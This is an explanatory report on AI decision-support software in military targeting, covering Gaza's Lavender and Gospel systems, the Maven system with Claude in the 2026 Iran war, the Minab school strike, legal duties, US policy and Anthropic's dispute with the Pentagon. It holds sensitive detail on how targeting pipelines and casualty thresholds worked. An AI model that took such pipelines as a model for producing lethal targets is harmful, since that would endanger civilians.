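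When reporters asked whether AI had contributed to the mistake, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI at any point in the targeting, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. Unless a military records which strikes used AI, it cannot find out whether AI makes strikes safer.

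### Gaza: lists of people and buildings

Israel used a program called the Gospel to propose buildings as targets and another called Lavender to propose people. Most public knowledge of both comes from +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, which interviewed Israeli intelligence officers on condition of anonymity.

The Gospel searched intelligence for buildings with suspected links to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, such as command posts, weapons stores and fighters' homes. It recommended them to an analyst, who could pass them on as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the army used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that its new system had produced 100 a day. By the military's count, it struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, or about 430 a day. In the 51-day war of 2014,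 it struck between 5,000 and 6,000, or about 110 a day.

Lavender reportedly worked in four steps:

1. Developers gave it data on known members of the two armed groups.
2. It learned which features set them apart, such as contact with other members or frequent changes of phone.
3. It looked for the same features in data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100.
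4. Officers chose the score above which a person became a potential target.

At one stage the list had 37,000 names. Before relying on it, staff reportedly checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 percent correct. If that held for the whole list, some 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The true number may have been higher, because the training data reportedly included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run internal security ministry, some of whom were civilians. A person in regular contact with fighters may be a relative, a neighbour or a police officer rather than a fighter.

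Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a listed man entered his family home. An officer then reviewed the name, reportedly for about 20 seconds. One officer told +972 that he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Checking all 37,000 names would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, compared with 18,500 hours at half an hour each.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that attacking it was lawful. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a database can contain scores and a rule can require an independent examination without setting its length. But the military and the officers contradict each other on whether the software predicted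 who was a militant. Six officers described Lavender to +972, so their account is unlikely to be a complete invention, but outsiders have seen neither the software nor the sample behind the 90 percent figure.

### Casualty limits and the software's share

The army, not the software, decided how many civilian deaths it would accept. According to +972's sources, officers could accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a junior fighter in the first weeks of the war, and more than 100 for some senior commanders. These limits are better documented than anything about Lavender. *The New York Times* investigated them separately, interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials and reviewing dozens of military records, and published its findings in December 2024. An order issued on 7 October 2023, the day of Hamas's attack, let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that risked killing up to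 20 civilians each, far more than in Israel's earlier wars in Gaza. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after that day but said it had kept to the law.

An invented example shows how the limits and the software's errors combine. Suppose an army has a list of 1,000 men, 100 of whom are not fighters, and attacks each of them at home. Every strike kills the man and four civilians with him. The strikes kill 4,100 civilians, four in each home plus the 100 men listed by mistake. Perfect software would leave those 100 men off the list, saving them and their families, but 3,600 civilians would still die. If the army instead kept the faulty list but attacked only men who were alone, 100 civilians would die.

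In this example, a stricter limit saves eight times as many civilians as perfect software would (4,000 instead of 500). The software still matters because it makes the list long. If analysts working by hand could have named only 100 men in the same time, the same limits would have led to about a tenth as many deaths. A permissive limit is most dangerous when combined with a program that produces targets faster than people can find them.

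In August 2025, +972, Local Call and *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of that May. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, so the named fighters made up 17 percent of the total. The Israeli military called the figures incorrect, and the database would not include fighters Israel had never identified. The figures suggest that a very high share of the dead were civilians, but they cannot show which deaths resulted from a recommendation by Lavender or the Gospel.

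### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven, but does not explain how it made the comparison. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that on 8 April the White House put the total for the first 38 days at more than 13,000 targets, including over 2,000 command posts, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. The first day's total was about three times the resulting average of 340 a day, which suggests that staff had prepared many of its targets in advance.

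Through the language model Claude, commanders could ask Maven for lists of one kind of target, such as radar stations, ranked by importance. Once damage reports came in, the system could produce a new list within minutes. Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*

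Estimates of how much of the targeting the software did are vague. The technology site The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus states that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. "Supported" could mean that an algorithm found the target, or only that an officer looked up a long-known site on Maven's map. Nobody has published how many targets the software was first to identify.

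Central Command says humans make the final decision on what to attack. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in a video briefing on 11 March that AI tools sifted data in seconds so that leaders could "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". The command has not disclosed how many people reviewed the targets, how long they took or how many targets they rejected, so outsiders cannot judge how careful the reviews were.

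Authorities had counted more than 1,200 dead in Iran by 10 March, according to Airwars, which also found that far more sites were hit in the first days than in any recent American or Israeli campaign. The pace did not bring a quick victory. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that nearly nine months later, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The software could help them hit more targets but could not determine whether doing so would end the war.

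### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and a neighbouring pharmacy in Minab, in southern Iran. It was the start of the school week, and families were hurrying to bring their children home.

Sources disagree about how many people died. Airwars's incident record (2026), last updated in October, lists at least 157 killed, the vast majority of them children, and at least 95 wounded. NPR's report, carried by Michigan Public (2026), gave at least 165 in March. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations said at least 175, according to The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026), and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gave about 180 in May. Lower figures, such as The Decoder's estimate of 120, count only children. Even 157 deaths would make the strike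 one of the deadliest for civilians in the recent history of the US military.

The building had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) compound. The IRGC is a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that the building had separate entrances by early 2016, ten years before the strike, and an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017, according to a *Washington Post* analysis republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anyone who had looked closely at recent images had a good chance of noticing the change.

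By mid-March a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault, an unnamed official told NPR. The intelligence still listed the school as a military site. Since then, officials and other sources have given the press several explanations for how it stayed on the target list:

- In March, officials told *The New York Times* that the error was "unlikely to have been the result of new technology" and called it human error in wartime.
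- In July, three sources told CNN that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The alerts were built into the Pentagon's own target-development software, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
- The *Los Angeles Times* reported that an analyst had noticed the change of use and flagged it in 2019. The note never reached the people choosing targets, because the systems that held the information did not communicate.
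- In September, press reports on an unreleased Pentagon review listed three contributing factors: outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Maven.

There could have been both a note that nobody saw and warnings that officials ignored. The note concerned this building, whereas the warnings may have been only that an entry was old. An officer who dismissed such a warning would have known that nobody had checked the building for years, but not that it was a school.

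The September reports are the strongest public evidence against the software, but they are second-hand and give it only part of the blame. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) goes further than the findings it describes. "Reliance" could mean that staff assumed anything on Maven's map was up to date, that the pace Maven made possible left no time for a recheck, or even that an algorithm moved the site up a ranked list. None of the published accounts establishes which of these happened, or that a headquarters without Maven would have spared the school. The same outdated entry could have led to the same strike with paper lists.

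Klare writes that the site went onto an "AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision", but also that AI's role in the strike is unclear. If CNN's sources are right, the software that people blame displayed warnings about the age of the data, and heeding them might have prevented the disaster.

Palantir says the military is responsible for targeting, a position that Gülen (2026), in *Not our role*, described as shifting the blame. The company also says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). That fairly describes the public record, but the record is limited because the Pentagon has not released its findings.

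The formal investigation began in March, and in May Admiral Cooper told Congress that it was "coming to an end". By early July the administration had neither accepted blame nor published anything, although an official told the Associated Press, in a reconstruction carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. The Pentagon also delayed a separate review of the intelligence, according to CNN reporting in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) reports that lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July. In October the Pentagon was planning to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian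 Kids* (2026). The elections took place on 3 November, and the findings were still unpublished on 26 November.

### Do these systems save civilians or endanger them?

Supporters argue that a commander who sees more can harm fewer people. Software can detect a shepherd walking into view, compare smaller weapons, or keep monitoring when a tired analyst looks away. It might also find an hour when a building is empty. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality" because people validate the labels in the same interface that displays them. This is plausible, but CSIS supports it by describing the workflow, not with error rates or casualty figures.

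Critics argue that speed leaves less time for checks and that more targets lead to more strikes. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House told The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, that approval could become "a mere formality". Military accounts support the point about volume, since both Israeli and American officials credit their systems with producing or processing targets much faster.

Both sides can be right, because the death toll is a product of two numbers:

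civilian deaths = strikes × civilian deaths per strike

If better information halves the deaths per strike but the army strikes five times as often, total deaths rise by a factor of 2.5 (0.5 × 5). In Somalia, strikes rose by a factor of 2.4 and minimum deaths per strike by a factor of 1.3, which together give the threefold rise in deaths.

Supporters can reply that governments choose the number of strikes. Without Maven, the United States might have attacked the same 13,000 targets over six months with poorer information about each, and caused as much total harm or more. But a slower campaign would have given staff more time to discover an error such as the one in Minab, and governments more time to stop. An army could use the time that software saves to check targets more carefully, but the reports from Gaza and CNN's account of Minab suggest that armies under pressure use that time to attack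 more.

The claim about speed and volume is currently the better supported of the two. The systems have raised the number of targets, and no published data show that deaths per strike have fallen enough to offset the increase. This does not prove that the software increases harm, because looser rules, higher casualty limits and staff cuts accompanied it in all three wars.

### Data that would settle the question

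Armies could separate these causes if they recorded, for every strike, whether software or a person first proposed the target, how long people reviewed it, when somebody last confirmed what the site was used for, how many civilian deaths they expected, and how many they later found. They would also need to record the proposals they rejected, or they would miss cases where a system helped staff reject bad targets.

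If 20 percent of strikes harm civilians without the software and 15 percent do with it, a study would need about 900 strikes with the software and 900 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Shabibi's comparison had 217 strikes in total. The campaign in Iran was large enough, but if Maven supported almost every strike there, there are too few strikes without it to compare. Researchers could instead compare targets proposed by the software with targets proposed by people, or hurried reviews with thorough ones, under the same rules of engagement.

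Average deaths per strike can also mislead because a few attacks account for much of the harm. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes a report to Congress in which the Pentagon accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians. A study that missed those two strikes would make the campaign look far safer than it was. Studies therefore need to count how often strikes harm civilians as well as how many die, and to include reports from local witnesses, whom military reviews have often disbelieved.

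An army could test the software without waiting for another war. It could take several hundred old targets whose true use it now knows, including some schools and clinics, and have one group of staff review them with the software and another without it. Varying the time allowed would show how much of the error comes from the software and how much from haste. The Pentagon, however, has sharply cut its work on testing major weapons systems and assessing risks to civilians, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University.

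## Who must decide under law and policy

No treaty on the laws of war mentions AI, but the existing rules apply equally to a strike that software has recommended. The duties fall on people. Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions, addresses its precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so they cover the staff officer who prepares a target as well as the commander who approves it. Russia and Ukraine have joined the protocol. The United States, Israel and Iran have not, but the main duties are also customary law, which binds states because they have long accepted it in practice.

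### Three duties in an attack

Distinction means attacking only fighters, civilians who take a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A former barracks now used as a clinic no longer qualifies. An attacker who doubts whether a school or house has a military use must presume that it does not.

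Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

The duty of precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, to warn civilians if circumstances permit, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones.

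| Duty | What software can contribute | What a person has to evaluate |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | A label, a probability, the date of the last check | Whether the remaining doubt is small enough, and what advantage the attack would bring now |
| Proportionality | Blast models, estimates of who is nearby | How much the advantage is worth, and whether the harm would be excessive |
| Precaution | New images, other weapons or times, an alert when people appear | Which further checks are feasible, and whether to wait or stop |

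The protocol does not set a percentage of certainty at which doubt ends. A commander might accept a 90 percent chance of being right about a lone truck that could fire within minutes, but not about a building with a playground.

Proportionality is harder to automate because civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit. Developers could train a program on commanders' past decisions, but it would reproduce their standards. If those commanders had accepted 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior fighter, the program would rate similar strikes as proportionate.

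The rule also applies to each attack separately, not to the war as a whole. A thousand attacks, each expected to kill one civilian, could all be lawful even though together they would kill about a thousand civilians. Software that lets an army attack more targets can therefore increase civilian deaths even if every strike is lawful.

Courts judge commanders by what a reasonable person would have concluded from the information available at the time. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic on the charge of devastating northern Norway without military need, because he had wrongly but honestly believed that Soviet troops were close behind. By the same reasoning, a false label may excuse a commander who had good grounds to trust it. But a commander who ignores an on-screen warning that the data are ten years old has a weaker defence,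 because the warning is also available information.

### Does AI strengthen precaution or hollow it out?

One view is that AI makes more precautions feasible. If a search for recent images of a building used to take a day and now takes a minute, an officer can no longer blame lack of time for skipping it. Better software would make the duty to take precautions stricter. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security, states that AI can enable "precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". Wood and colleagues cite a philosophical defence of deferring to decision-support systems under certain conditions. If a program reliably identifies launchers better than analysts do, overruling it on a hunch could endanger civilians.

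The opposing view is that militaries keep the procedure but stop doing the checking, as in the reported 20-second approvals in Gaza. Wood and colleagues list concerns that these systems may increase civilian harm, weaken people's control and influence decisions by how they frame the options. An army that works at such a pace can also call a longer check infeasible, although it chose the pace that made it so. That excuse is plausible when a missile battery has a minute to react, but weak when the target is a fixed building that has been on a list for years.

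Which view proves right depends largely on how an army uses the time it saves. If software cuts the time needed to prepare a target from 60 minutes to 10, an analyst who used to prepare eight targets in an eight-hour day can prepare 48, or still prepare eight and spend an extra 50 minutes checking each.

A human check is still useful when software makes fewer mistakes than an analyst, because an independent second check catches some of the mistaken targets that the first misses. Where there is time for both checks, it would be hard to argue that the second is not feasible.

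### Who answers for an error?

Under command responsibility, commanders can be guilty of crimes that their subordinates commit. For a conviction, the Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, requires that the commander had effective control over the forces, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The United States, Israel, Iran, Russia and China are not members of the court, but many national and international courts have applied similar rules.

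Command responsibility is a poor fit for errors by decision-support software. It requires a crime by a subordinate, and software cannot commit one. The people involved have usually made a mistake, whereas the war crime of attacking civilians generally requires intent. Some courts have accepted recklessness, which might cover an officer who dismissed repeated warnings, as officials reportedly did before the strike on the school in Minab.

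Suppose a clerk copies an old record of a building that is now a school, and the database stamps the record with today's date. The software ranks the building highly as a target, an analyst confirms that it stands at the right coordinates, and a commander approves the strike, which destroys the school. The clerk did not choose the target. The developer can reply that the program processed its data correctly, the analyst that the record looked current, and the commander that trained staff had checked it. Each may have acted reasonably on what the previous person or program provided.

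Blame was hard to assign before AI too. On 3 October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had taken off without data on protected sites. The coordinates they received were for an open field, so they looked for a building that matched a spoken description and chose the hospital. Staff at a headquarters had the hospital on their no-strike list but did not realise that the crew was about to fire on it. Military investigators found violations of the laws of war but no war crime, because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people but prosecuted nobody.

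AI adds steps to such a chain and can make some of them harder to reconstruct. If a supplier has since updated the model, investigators may be unable to reproduce the output the analyst saw. They need the version of the software, its input, its score and a record of what appeared on the screen.

An inquiry should also examine decisions made above the analyst's level. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting, consider it "likely incorrect" that Israeli operators had only seconds to decide on Lavender's proposals, as early reports claimed. They think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. If so, the most important decision was the choice of a threshold, and whoever chose it is responsible.

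A state is responsible for violations by its armed forces whether or not any individual is guilty, and it may owe compensation. But victims rarely have a court where they can enforce this responsibility.

### Does Directive 3000.09 cover decision support?

The latest published text of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons seems to be that of 25 January 2023. As Lawfare explains, it sets out which systems need an extra review before development. It does not prohibit any type of weapon. It also does not require a human in the loop, and Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treats the common belief that it does as a myth. The directive does not specify which levels of human judgement are "appropriate".

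The directive's exemption for systems that are not weapons seems to leave out software such as Maven, but its definition of semi-autonomous weapon systems could cover such software. The Department of Defense includes in that definition functions that decision-support software performs, such as "cuing potential targets to operators" and ranking targets, provided that an operator still decides which ones to attack.

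On the most natural reading, the directive covers such functions when they are part of a weapon, such as a missile launcher that suggests targets to its crew, but not when they are part of a separate program that serves a whole headquarters, such as Maven. A lawyer could argue that the directive covers Maven too, because the Pentagon's dictionary counts the equipment and services that a weapon needs as part of the weapon system. But Maven also handles maps, supplies and intelligence reports, so this argument would require a very broad reading of "weapon system".

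Purely semi-autonomous weapons do not need the review by senior officials, but they still need clear displays, data sources that staff can audit, and realistic testing against an adversary who adapts. If these rules applied to Maven, the Pentagon would have to test whether users notice an outdated record.

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The order also requires testing of AI systems and the ability to monitor and correct them. Its accountability clause makes commanders responsible for protecting free speech, privacy and civil liberties but does not mention harm to civilians in war, though another clause requires AI to operate within applicable law. The order, which Nguyen and Horowitz examine in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*,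 places accountability within the chain of command and not with outside regulators. Senator Ruben Gallego worried about the short deadline and asked the Pentagon how the new directive would prevent attacks on American troops, including those that result from targeting recommendations (Gallego, 2026).

### What Congress has required and proposed

According to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, the US defence act for fiscal 2026 contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI, many meant to speed up its adoption. The act also creates a committee of senior Pentagon officials to make policy on evaluating advanced AI.

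The act's wording on targeting and launch authority is narrower than it sounds. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* describes section 1654, which bars the Pentagon from buying missile interception as a subscription or pay-per-use service. The section refers to decisions "including targeting, launch authorization, and engagement of airborne or spaceborne threats", and is evidently meant to keep a contractor from controlling missile defence. It sets no limit on how much an officer may rely on software, and it does not apply to air strikes or artillery fire on ground targets.

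The House Armed Services Committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would extend the directive to AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, including planning and the choice of weapons. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change". He said that conventional planning involves many specialists who check one another, whereas it is almost impossible to see how an AI reached its result. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supported oversight but warned that Congress might be slow to loosen restrictions as the technology improved.

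The Senate committee's version, approved on 10 June, is more specific. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that it would require ways for people to intervene, records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a database of failures and near misses. It would also prohibit AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not from helping to choose nuclear targets. The records would help investigators examine the kind of chain that makes blame hard to assign. But the Senate text relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose budget the administration proposed to cut by two-thirds. Both texts were committee drafts, and Liang considered the Senate rules' path to final passage uncertain.

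### International rules and their gaps

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. It covers decision support as well as weapons, and nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. One provision calls for training people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and resist automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding and has no inspectors. An early version called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the final text of November 2023 omitted this provision.

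The main UN talks take place under a treaty on conventional weapons and concern lethal autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that these weapons still have no agreed international definition. The talks work by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement, and they have not produced a treaty. A draft from May 2025 would have states take measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias. This bias is just as relevant to programs that propose a target and leave the attack to people, but such programs are outside the talks' subject. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a separate resolution on military AI in general, in which it mainly asked governments for their views.

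The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has called since 2021 for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. It wants to ban weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict and weapons that target people, and to limit the targets, duration and area of the rest. It has not proposed a ban on decision-support systems, which it says may assist human judgement but must not replace it, because the legal duties belong to people.

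States that have joined Additional Protocol I must check whether any new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful. Lawyers disagree about whether targeting software counts as a means or method. A state that thinks it does not can put an update into service without a legal review, even if the update changes which buildings appear on the target list.

### What the United States and China have agreed

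The clearest written commitment concerns nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima in November 2024, according to the summary published by the White House. This is a political statement, not a treaty, and it covers only the final decision, so AI could still estimate whether a missile attack is under way and recommend a response.

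In September 2026, after another summit, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

The US and Chinese leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that China's account of the meeting called for keeping AI "always under human control". Trump said that both sides saw a need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

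Even if Bessent's account is accurate, "involved" is a low standard, since it includes an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds. Neither government can observe how the other's officers use their software, so a useful agreement would probably have to start with things both can describe, such as who may approve a strike and how a headquarters reports an accident.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

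A supplier can also try to limit what an army does with its AI. Anthropic, whose Claude models ran inside Maven, had relaxed its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on the court's opinion to summarise what followed. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

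The government argues that a company able to influence a model the armed forces depend on could interfere with their operations. The restrictions on Ukraine's Starshield terminals later showed how quickly a change of settings can disrupt an army. The broader argument is that elected leaders and the law, not a contractor, should determine what the military may do. The June memorandum adopted this position by ordering that no company be able to disable or substantially change a military AI system without government approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out that a company could then not withdraw its model, even over safety concerns.

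Anthropic argues that the government's reading of the law gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that the company did not get the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A company that refuses certain work is not necessarily a saboteur, and the Pentagon could have bought from another supplier without declaring Anthropic a security risk. The government can reply that Claude was already built into its systems, so a disagreement with Anthropic could affect operations under way.

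Courts have reached different conclusions about two designations. In August 2026 a federal court in California found one to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, which was made under a 2018 law on procurement security. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude was a security risk. Both rulings can stand because the designations were made under different laws, and the Washington ruling is enough to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's systems.

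On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, and full-court rehearings are rare.

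The two prohibitions would not have settled how an officer may use a target recommendation. Claude could list and rank Iranian radar stations without breaching a ban on autonomous warfare, because people approved the strikes. If Anthropic wins, suppliers will have more freedom to refuse certain uses, but the armed forces' own rules will still determine how long an officer must spend checking a target.
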